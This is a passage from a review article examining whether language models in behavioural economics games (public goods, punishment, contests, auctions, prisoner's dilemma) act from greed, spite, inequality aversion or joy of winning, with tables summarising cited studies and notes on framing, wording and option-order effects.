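The design also produced an m above 1 by accident, when an agent was the only member of its group and got back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributed. In round 14, o1-preview calculated that contributing all 20 tokens alone would bring its total to 52. This does not test rivalry, because a lone agent's contribution helps nobody else and so does not lower its relative standing.

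The researchers varied the rules for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini. Llama's behaviour hardly changed. With a multiplier of 1.6, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average. Its average fell to 1.4 when they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which increased the return on each contributed token, and to 4.0 when they lowered it to 1.2. These were single runs, so the differences may be noise. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% of its choices to 46%.

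### Greed or rivalry?

Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning models may have inherited a zero-sum "mindset", in which one player's gain is another's loss, because AI reasoning techniques grew partly out of programs that beat people at poker. Their other results fit this explanation poorly.

A player that wants to beat its partner would keep everything in the dictator game, but the four reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42%. DeepSeek R1 gave away 28 points there, where each point given was worth one point to the recipient. Yet it never contributed in the public goods game, where giving up 50 points would have given the other three players 150 in total. A player with a stable concern for others would be more generous in the public goods game. R1 may have been recalling a typical answer to each game, since its gift is close to the human average in the dictator game and the textbook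 prediction for a public goods game is to give nothing.

Li and Shirado also gave the models ways to hurt another player at a small loss to themselves. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points, which the experimenter doubled, and the partner had given nothing back. This left the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A spiteful player would punish at any lambda above 0.2, and an inequality-averse one at any alpha above 0.25. OpenAI's o1 punished in 4 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 13. The reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek punished in 74 and 79 trials, compared with 100 and 90 for the same companies' ordinary models.

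In a second game, the model was a bystander with 100 points. Another participant took points from a third, which left the taker with 130 and the victim with 50, and the model could again give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. Both formulas make punishment less attractive here than in the first game, because the model trails the taker by much less and the taker is only one of two other players. Yet GPT-4o punished in 98 trials as a bystander and 13 as the victim, and o1 in 59 and 4. If the models had been punishing to improve their own position, they would have punished more often as the victim. The pattern looks more like they were applying a rule about fair treatment of others.

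The rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning* point the same way. Giving another agent a reward token lowers the giver's score relative to that agent's by 2 points, so a difference maximiser would do it only in the hope of a larger return. Every model, including the reasoning models, gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design on an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which people punished 1.66 times for every reward.

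o1-mini explained its free-riding by writing that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thousands of such explanations into 15 categories, including payoff maximisation, risk aversion and concern for reputation. No category covered finishing ahead of others, so GPT-4o would most likely have put an explanation about winning under payoff maximisation, and the results cannot rule out rivalry as a motive.

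The prompts offer a little more evidence. In the published example, an agent's record of each past round ends with its rank. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' points game also told models where they stood, and GPT-5 mini explained its choice by citing how it compared with its peer. In the published excerpts from o1-mini and o1-preview, the agents compare payoffs to work out which group pays better, and they never mention their rank.

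This evidence suggests that the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 held back for a reason closer to greed than rivalry, or because they recalled that free-riding is the textbook answer. Abels and colleagues' estimates for their three 2026 models point the same way, though their formula could not have detected a preference for earning more than the other players.

### Who gets punished, and why it matters

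Punishment in public goods games usually comes in a second stage. After seeing what everyone gave, a player can spend one of its tokens to remove 3 from another player. An example shows how this stage separates motives. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and m is 0.4. One player gives 10 tokens, and the others, A, B and C, give 14, 8 and 11. Everyone receives 17.2 points from the project, so the first player has 27.2 points, A has 23.2, B has 29.2 and C has 26.2.

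B gave the least and is therefore ahead. If the player spends one token on punishing B, the player, B and C all end up with 26.2. An inequality-averse player would do this if its alpha and beta add up to more than 1.5. Punishing someone who gave less than you can come from a dislike of being behind as easily as from a wish to enforce a norm. It may also raise the player's earnings if the target responds by giving more in later rounds.

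A gave the most and is behind the player. Spending one token to punish A widens the player's lead over A from 4 points to 6, but it also puts the player further behind B and erases its lead over C. An inequality-averse player never does this. Researchers call it antisocial punishment when players spend tokens to punish someone who gave more than they did. It resembles burning a poorer player's money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, and spite is the most natural explanation when people do it, unless they have something to avenge.

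Even spite does not easily explain antisocial punishment if the player cares about its rivals' average payoff. Taking 3 tokens from one of three rivals costs the player 1 token and lowers that average by only 1 token, so the player would need a lambda above 1, higher than a difference maximiser's. Spite explains the punishment only if the player has singled out one rival, in which case a lambda above 1/3 towards that rival is enough.

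Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in different societies and found that antisocial punishment varied between them. Where people punish generous players, the threat of punishment no longer encourages contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* explains that antisocial punishment in people can be understood as free-riders retaliating against the cooperators they hold responsible for their own punishment.

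### Small models that punish generous players

That June 2026 working draft, by an independent researcher, is also the study that gave language models this second stage. Its title refers to level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and so on. The researcher tested only Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's 2024 open-weight family, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and an m of 0.4, following the rules of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.

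In the table of punishment results, the second column shows how much the average contribution in the last round changed when players could punish each other. The third and fourth show how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it gave, so a positive number means that generous players were punished more. The last column is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

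| Model size (parameters) | Change in final contribution | Extra punishment per token given, all rounds | Extra punishment per token given, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
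| 32 billion | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

The chance to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' at every size. Of the six model sizes, three punished generous players more overall, two showed almost no pattern, and the largest punished those who gave little. The tendency to punish generous players appeared at 1.5 billion parameters, vanished at 3 billion, returned at 7 billion and reversed at 32 billion, which should not happen if the models had a taste for spite. The researcher calls the pattern unstable and asks for a replication before anyone relies on it.

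The researcher argues that the antisocial pattern cannot be retaliation, because it appears in round 1, before anyone has done anything to avenge. This argument holds for the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion model punished low contributors in round 1, and its punishment of generous ones appears only when the whole game is counted, so it may partly be a reaction to earlier events.

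The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against retaliation than they look. The punishment prompt printed in the study lists what each player gave in the current round but omits any punishment the model received earlier. Without that information a model cannot retaliate, so the correlations would be close to zero even for a model that would retaliate if it had it.

The same prompt gives the contributions but not the payoffs. To see that the member who gave 14 tokens is behind, a model has to work out that giving more means earning less. A small model that skips this step may react to the largest number on the list. The researcher similarly describes a reflex aimed at "the most conspicuous contributor". A separate test supports this explanation. The researcher told each model what the others would give on average and asked for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others,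 the 32-billion model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion model, which had the strongest antisocial pattern, gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. A model that barely adjusts to what the others give seems unlikely to be calculating how to widen its lead.

A program also converted each model's written answer into numbers and recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read an answer, so the models may have punished more than the results show.

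### Four words for the same penalty

The researcher ran four versions of the second stage, calling what players could assign "punishment", "deduction points", "fees" or just "points". In every version, the prompt stated that each unit cost the player 1 token and removed 3 from the target. The table shows the average contribution in the last round.

| Model size (parameters) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
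|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Contributions were highest under the harshest word, "punishment", in three of the four models and lowest under it in the other. The researcher concludes that the cost of the penalty, not its name, depresses contributions. But the name still mattered. At 14 billion parameters, contributions under "points" were little more than half of those under "punishment". The researcher also reports that the tendency to punish generous players changed substantially with the wording, but doesn't give the figures. They would be useful because a model asked to "assign points" might treat points as a mark for good behaviour and give the most to whoever contributed the most, which would look exactly like antisocial punishment.

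The researcher also varied the description of the main game, with a competitive version that told models they were "competing over 10 rounds to earn the most tokens for yourself" and called the other players rivals. The larger models opened with lower contributions in this version, while the smaller ones gave more. Because the prompt then asked each model to maximise its own earnings, it mixed the motives of earning more and beating rivals. With an m of 0.4, a model with either motive does best by giving nothing.

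Generosity in these models seems to come largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-trained models opened with clearly higher contributions than base models, the largest effect on opening contributions in the study. Contributions in the human data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, so the models did not become more competitive as the game went on.

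### Competing to be the manager

Position can also mean holding an office. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager to the public goods game. Five agents received 20 tokens a round, with an m of 0.32. The manager saw what each agent gave and could spend tokens to reward or punish. Every five rounds, the agents voted on who should be manager. Candidates gave speeches and could send voters private messages offering deals. The researchers accessed the models in June 2026 but used older ones: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

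The job had no salary in the standard version, paid 5 tokens a round in another and cost 3 tokens a round in a third. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
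| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models began offering deals only when the job paid, and deal-making fell when it cost money, as you would expect if the agents wanted the salary. The prompt had also told them to maximise their own total earnings, so an agent that campaigned for a paid job was following instructions.

Claude and Qwen offered deals even when the manager received no salary. They may have valued the office itself, but a manager can also raise its own income by getting the others to contribute. Since the manager gets back 0.32 of each token contributed, even the job that cost 3 tokens a round would pay for itself if it led the group to give about 9.4 more tokens a round. Seyedin and colleagues did not measure how much payoff an agent would give up to become or remain manager, so their results do not show a positional preference. A job that cost tokens and carried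 a title but no power over the others would come much closer to testing for one.

In the game without a manager, some of these models gave more than greed or rivalry would explain. Although the prompt told them to maximise their own earnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave about 10 of their 20 tokens on average, and Gemini gave 12. Grok gave 1.5 and Qwen nothing, which fits either motive. These averages are rough. Gemini contributed something in 96% of its decisions in this experiment, but in only 55.5% in another whose conditions appear to be the same. DeepSeek's rate rose from 64% to 97% between the two. The researchers ran each setting at most five times and warn against reading much into small differences.

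## Do models overpay to win contests and auctions?

A contest can show whether a player wants to earn more or to beat its rival, because a player that wants to beat its rival spends more than one that only wants to earn more. The usual public goods game cannot separate these motives.

### What spending in a contest reveals

The students in the applause experiment played a Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending and nobody gets back what they spent. A player that spends 30 points against a rival's 10 has a three-in-four chance of winning.

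With a prize of V, a player that spends x against a rival's y expects to earn

V × x/(x + y) − x

Spending one more point costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by V × y/(x + y)². A player that cares only about its own payoff keeps spending until that gain falls to 1. If both players do this, they spend the same amount, so V/(4x) = 1 and each spends V/4. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 and expects to earn 25.

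For a spiteful player, keeping the prize from the rival is also worth lambda × V, so winning is worth (1 + lambda) × V in total. Two such players each spend (1 + lambda) × V/4. Two difference maximisers spend 50 each, which uses up the whole prize, so they earn nothing on average.

Overspending has other possible causes. One is what economists call joy of winning, the value a player puts on winning apart from the prize. If a win is worth w extra points, each player spends (V + w)/4, so a w of 50 leads to the same bid of 37.5 as a lambda of 0.5. Disliking inequality can also raise spending, because the loser ends up behind by the whole prize. The same derivation with the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives a bid of 30 when alpha is 1 and beta is 0.5.

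Two changes to the contest help to separate these motives. The first sets the prize to zero. The second replaces the rival with a computer that spends a fixed amount and collects nothing, so the player has nobody to harm or envy. The table shows how much each kind of player spends.

| Player | Prize 100, rival of the same kind | Prize 0, rival of the same kind | Prize 100, computer that spends 25 |
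|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Inequality aversion, alpha 1, beta 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Spite, lambda 0.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Joy of winning, w = 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 36.2 |

When the prize is worth nothing, only a player that enjoys winning will spend money to win it. A rank bonus gives a player no reason to spend, because spending would leave it poorer. Playing against a computer is a less certain test, because beating a machine may bring less joy than beating a person.

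### How much people overpay

People usually spend too much in these contests. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, had 81 students at Florida State University play 25 rounds in groups of three for a prize V of 240 points. The equilibrium bid is 2V/9, or about 53 points. The students spent 85 on average, so each group spent an average of about 255 points competing for 240. Spending fell with experience but was still about 80 per student in the last five rounds.

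From those last rounds, Nelson and Ryvkin estimated a joy of winning of 119.73 points, about half the prize. Spite could explain the same bids. If each student subtracted lambda times the average payoff of the other two from their own payoff, the equilibrium bid would be (1 + lambda/2) × 2V/9, which is 80 when lambda is almost exactly 1. The students may have enjoyed winning or been difference maximisers, or some may have misjudged the odds.

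Spite can't explain bids for a worthless prize, because winning it takes no money from rivals. When Sheremeta offered participants a prize of zero in *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010), about 40% of them still paid to try to win it. Some may have bid because they thought they were supposed to. A language model might likewise name a positive number because it was asked for a bid, so prompts for this test should state that a bid of zero is allowed.

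Joy of winning describes even people's behavior only roughly. In other versions of Nelson and Ryvkin's contest, some players moved first and the rest saw how much those players had spent. If a win had still been worth about 120 extra points, the first movers would have spent between 101 and 135, but they spent between 60 and 80.

### The missing comparison

Teo's May 2026 review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reported that no published study had compared language models with people in Tullock contests or in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays and the highest bidder is certain to win. A limited preprint search in October 2026 found no later comparison.

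The review covers 15 studies of other games. Its table has 18 entries because three studies appear under two headings. Seven entries concern bargaining, five cooperation, four coordination and two auctions. The table lists no human subjects for two of the 15 studies, although Teo says all 15 compare models with people. He concludes that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the textbook solution. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could seldom say how large a difference was.

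One game in the review does have a winner. Players guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. Teo's later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that models guessed around 18 where people guessed 37. The models were closer to the equilibrium, which is 0. Because guessing is free, the game can't show whether models overpay to win.

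Teo proposes that models retrieve the solutions of famous games from their training text, while people depart from those solutions in systematic ways. If so, models should spend V/4 in a Tullock contest and people should spend more. His own evidence fits this idea poorly in at least one game, the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing but the models in his table give more than people do.

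If Teo is right, a bid of V/4 from a model would be weak evidence about its preferences. Experimenters could test this by refunding half of everyone's spending. A player that cares only about its own payoff should then spend V/2, so a model that still answers 25 for a prize of 100 is probably recalling the standard game.

### A contest without a winner

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro in a game with the same payoff formula as a Tullock contest. Each agent bids for part of a shared resource, pays its bid, and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Every bidder gets something and nobody wins outright, so joy of winning gives agents little reason to bid more, though spite would still raise their bids.

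When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, their bids settled at the equilibrium over repeated play. In the two-player example, where the whole resource is worth 2, each agent bids 0.5 at equilibrium, while difference maximisers would each bid 1 and earn nothing. This is the most direct evidence that a 2026 model doesn't overpay. But the prompt gave Gemini the formula and told it what to maximise, so the result shows that it can follow a self-interested instruction and leaves open what it would do without one.

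Another prompt described ten rounds of play, explained that lower bids would leave everyone better off, and suggested bidding low to signal cooperation. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 and earned about 0.57, while its rival bid 0.2 and earned 1.13. The agent kept bidding 0.1, reasoning that it was still earning more than the 0.50 it had made before. Based on that round alone, a player with an alpha above 0.12 or a lambda above 0.11 would have preferred the old equilibrium, where each earned 0.50. But the agent expected its rival to come down to 0.1 as well, and the prompt had recommended bidding low.

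Yao and colleagues also estimated how much weight an agent put on its rival's payoff in a second game, in which two agents decide how much to produce and each unit lowers the price for both. A spiteful agent would have a weight below 0. The weight rose from 0 to 1 as the agents learned to cooperate, then fell back to 0 in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

When the researchers made the rival overproduce, the agent produced 5 units, although about 4.7 would have earned it the most that round. The extra output could look like spite, but Yao and colleagues attribute it to a dislike of unequal production. A lambda of 0.11 explains it equally well, and so does a return to the equilibrium of 5 units.

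In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which people and language models each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The entrant that sent more trips to a state won it, and the one that won more states won the match. When the models' strategies were added to those of about 200 people, people took all of the top ten places. Unused trips were worth nothing, so no entrant could overpay, and each match had one winner, so earning more and beating the rival were the same goal. The result therefore concerns skill. Skill also matters when interpreting other contests, because a model that bids badly may be trying just as hard to win as one that bids well.

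### Why a spiteful bidder bids too much

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own payoff should bid what the item is worth to it. If the item is worth 20, bidding 25 could mean winning at a price of 22 and losing 2 points, while bidding 15 could mean missing the chance to buy at 18.

Spite changes this because a losing bid can set the price that the winner pays. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (2003), Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis showed that a spiteful bidder bids more than the item is worth to it. A slightly higher bid takes points from the winner whenever the bidder comes second. The bidder may instead win and pay more than the item is worth, but a slight overbid rarely causes this, and the loss is small when it does.

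If values are spread evenly between 0 and H, the equilibrium bid for an item worth v is

v + lambda × (H − v)/(1 + 2 × lambda)

With H at 49 and a lambda of 0.5, a bidder with a value of 20 bids about 27. The overbid is largest for bidders with low values, because they are the most likely to lose, and it falls to zero at the highest value. Joy of winning adds the same w to every bid, so the way overbids vary with value could distinguish the two motives even when the average overbid could not.

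### Most models err the other way

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 auctions with five models. They revised the paper in September 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. In the basic setting, three copies of the same model each received a private value between 0 and 49 and bid once. The prompt told every bidder to maximise its expected profit.

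The researchers compared the models with approximate human results, which they reconstructed from published averages. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. It also shows whether bids tended to be above or below the theoretical bid. For the models, this comparison counts only bids that differed from the theoretical bid by more than 2%. In the first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and with three bidders the theoretical bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value.

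| Bidder | Second-price error | Direction | First-price error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 92% too high | 24.8% | 68% too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% too low | 27.6% | 86% too high |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | About two-thirds too high | 24.1% | 98% too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | All too low | 27.1% | 90% too high |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | One stray bid | 0.1% | No stray bids |
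| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 94% too low | 38.2% | 82% too low |

A spiteful bidder would overbid in both first-price and second-price auctions. GPT-4o and Gemini overbid in the first-price auction but underbid in the second-price one, and underbidding there lets the winner pay less. The simpler rule of always bidding 87% of one's value comes close to both results, since it would produce bids about 30% too high in the first-price auction and 13% too low in the second-price one.

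Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that overbid, as people tend to, and it stopped doing so on average when the auction was reworded. In a separate set of runs, its bids were on average 2.2% too high, relative to the average value. When Shah and colleagues described the same auction as a rising clock, with each bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out, Claude's bids fell to an average of 4.2% too low. The payoffs had not changed, so a stable dislike of the winner's profit should have kept the bids high.

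Some human overbidding is probably a mistake too. In another setting, where part of each item's value was common to all bidders, people's error was 9.3% with sealed bids and 3.5% when the price rose step by step and bidders chose when to leave. Spite probably doesn't explain the difference, because a spiteful bidder has as much reason to stay in too long as to submit too high a sealed bid.

GPT-5 mini, the newest of the five, bid almost exactly its value. Even if its whole 0.2% error had been overbidding, the formula above would imply a lambda of about 0.002, the same as its minimum acceptable offers implied in the ultimatum game. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model was told to maximise profit and bidding one's value is standard textbook advice. In the clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the best strategy without going through the steps, so the researchers recorded no bids.

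Models can overpay even when they aren't trying to beat anyone. In a third kind of auction, the item was worth the same to all three bidders, but each saw only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. All five models made substantial errors. Even GPT-5 mini's errors were 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. An experimenter testing whether a model values winning in itself should therefore tell it exactly what the prize is worth.

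### Buying status in a simulated city

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto studied a setting closer to everyday status. They used Gemma 3 27B to simulate 50 residents of Los Angeles, each with a life history and cash ranging from about $500 to more than $100,000. Over five simulated days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In the version with a social life, each agent also went on a first date every evening, which consisted of an 80-turn conversation.

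High-end goods such as Rolex watches and Chanel handbags drew 31% of bids in the version with dates and about 12% in the version without. They made up 35% of purchases with dates and 21% without. When the brands were invented, high-end goods drew 33% of bids with dates and 19% without.

Much of this follows from the design. Before acting, every agent answered three questions. The last was what "a person like me" does in such a situation, which invites the agent to copy the people it has met. At the start of each date, the program described one piece of clothing or accessory that the partner was wearing, but never food or gadgets. The agents' memories therefore filled with the kinds of goods the researchers were counting, and fashion came up in 85.6% of the dates.

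Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to social visibility, but the comparison also changes other things, since the version without a social life had no dates. Agents with a first date every evening had an ordinary reason to buy good clothes, especially since each started with a single low-quality garment. Keeping the dates but leaving out the descriptions of what people wore would show how much of the effect depends on seeing other people's possessions.

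Because the brands were invented, the model can't have been only repeating what it had learned about Chanel and Rolex. But the researchers gave the new goods similar prices and advertising text, so Gemma may still have associated them with luxury from the way people write about it, without having heard of a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag".

Cross and colleagues found that sales of one toy, the Labubu doll, rose as its price rose. They acknowledge that popularity may have pushed up the price, and a further experiment supports this. When they stopped sellers from raising prices, bids for status goods rose to 45% of the total, so the agents evidently wanted these goods even without rising prices. In one run, the price of a MacBook also rose sharply, though the program never showed it on a date, so social exposure may not explain every price jump.

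Cross and colleagues theorize that agents learn by imitation which purchases are appropriate. This differs from a positional preference, since an agent that buys the same handbag as its date ends up level with its date. An agent that wanted to be ahead would care whether other people had the bag too. Cross and colleagues could test for a positional preference by offering each agent a choice between a good bag that everyone can buy and a slightly worse one that nobody else will own.

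## How much depends on the wording of the game and on who the rival is?

Results in the earlier games often changed even though the payoffs stayed the same. Dictators gave less when the game was described as a currency trade, contributions to a common project varied with the name of a penalty, and some responders set different minimum offers for people than for other models. Researchers call the wording and context of a game its framing.

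Some changes in wording give a player no reason to choose differently, such as listing the same options in another order or counting in cents instead of dollars. If a model's answer changes anyway, the test is measuring something besides its preferences. Other changes, such as a different rival, can give a player a reason. Someone who wants to beat a stranger may not want to beat a sibling, and a player that expects a copy of itself to make the same choice can gain by cooperating. Stable preferences can lead to different answers in those cases.

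### The order of the options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models (including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to choose between two investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. The models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. In one set of questions, portfolios A and B were identical, so a model with no bias would pick each letter half the time. Nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option.

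Position bias mattered much less when the portfolios differed. When one had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it in every question, and the researchers write that the bias emerged only between identical or nearly identical options. But their score for favouring the better portfolio combines the answers from both orders, so a model could pick the first option both times and still get a perfect score, as long as it leaned towards the first option more strongly when that was the better portfolio.

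These were choices about risk, but they suggest where order would matter in a payoff menu. In the points game, option A always came first and gave both players the most points. Order is therefore unlikely to explain why a model chose B, but it could more easily explain some of the choices of A.

The order of the options is a bigger problem for Kerschbamer's test, which looks for the point at which a player is indifferent between two options. Suppose a model cares only about its own points but has a bias towards the first option worth 1.5 points, and the equal allocation (10, 10) always comes first. It takes an unequal allocation, (m, 7) or (m, 13), only when its own payoff m is above 11.5. An inequality-averse player with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 1/3 switches at exactly the same points. If the unequal option came first, the same model would take (9, 7) over (10, 10) and seem willing to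 give up a point to be ahead. Asking every question in both orders and combining the answers removes a constant bias. Buchanan and Foster did this before estimating each open-weight model's attitude to risk.

Adding an option also affected the answers. A third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds of choosing between those two, but by Buchanan and Foster's scores, it changed them roughly fivefold for GPT-4o and threefold for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences. When a researcher adds an outcome to a payoff menu to separate spite from a rank bonus, the option the model usually picks is therefore more reliable evidence than small changes in how often the model picks it.

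### Multiplying every payoff

A player who follows the Fehr-Schmidt formula or the spite formula plays the same way when every payoff is ten times larger, because the utility of every option also becomes ten times larger. A player with a fixed rank bonus may play differently, because a bonus of 3 points outweighs payoffs of a fraction of a point but hardly matters beside payoffs in the thousands. This player should compete hardest when the stakes are small.

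In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), each of five models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In a single round, a player that wants points and a player that wants to beat its rival both defect, so the game cannot separate the two motives. But it can show whether a model's behaviour stays the same when only the payoff units change.

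The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each model had to keep its penalty as low as possible. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompt in five languages and told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish.

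The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns show how many percentage points more the model cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, factors of 0.1 or less | Persona effect, factors of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
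| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size, and GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the stakes rose. A player with a fixed rank bonus would be expected to do the same. But Qwen became slightly less cooperative, and the personas had such odd effects that it is hard to treat any of these rates as a preference.

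At the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues write that their data do not establish why. One possible explanation is that the models read the penalties as rewards. The same numbers would then form another prisoner's dilemma with the options swapped. The option the researchers count as cooperation would earn a player more whatever the other player did, but both players would do better if both chose the other option. A selfish model that misread the numbers would therefore appear cooperative, and a cooperative one would appear selfish.

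The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this mistake, because they listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward. But misreading in those two languages cannot explain everything, because four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff size when prompted in English, where the goal matched the penalties. Researchers could check for misreading by asking each model, before the first round, which of two outcomes is better for it. Without this check, they could tell a model to be competitive and then measure the effect with the wrong sign.

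### The same dilemma in moral terms

Changing a game's description is less clear-cut than changing its units. Capraro and colleagues argue that people's preferences depend on how an action is described as well as on its outcomes. A player who cares about doing the right thing might reasonably cooperate more when a prompt presents defection as wrong, but a player who cares only about the two payoffs, including one who wants to beat its rival, has no reason to do so.

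Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in standard terms, in moral terms and in terms of risk. Two copies of the same model played each other 30 times under each wording. The largest difference in cooperation between any two wordings was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 9 points that was not statistically significant.

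The format of the persona mattered much more. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona in two formats, which they call plain and descriptive. It cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain one and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Part of the effect came from the models reacting to each other. Switching between the same two formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. Interaction enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini but shrank it for DeepSeek. Games between copies of one model can therefore overstate how much a change of prompt would alter that model's behavior toward a fixed rival.

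### Playing against a copy

A model that wants to beat others might treat a copy of itself differently from a stranger. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common project, which returned 0.8 points to each player for every point contributed. The prompt told each model that it was playing either another AI agent or a model with its own name. The second statement was false in the two-player games, because GPT-4o played Sonnet 4 and Llama played Qwen.

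As in the usual public goods game, a difference maximiser and a self-interested player that sees its partner as independent both keep all their points. But a self-interested player that expects a copy to match its choice should contribute everything, because it gets back 1.6 points for each point it contributes. Self-interest alone can therefore explain why a player cooperates more with a copy.

Before the game, the prompt told each model to put the collective first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it only the rules. The researchers then reran the experiment with reworded prompts that did not ask for reasoning or repeat the partner's identity in every round. The table shows how many more points two of the models contributed per round when they believed they were playing themselves, in games where both players had the same instruction.

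| Instruction to both players | GPT-4o, first version | GPT-4o, second version | Sonnet 4, first version | Sonnet 4, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the collective first | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Put your own payoff first | +3.0 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +0.5 |

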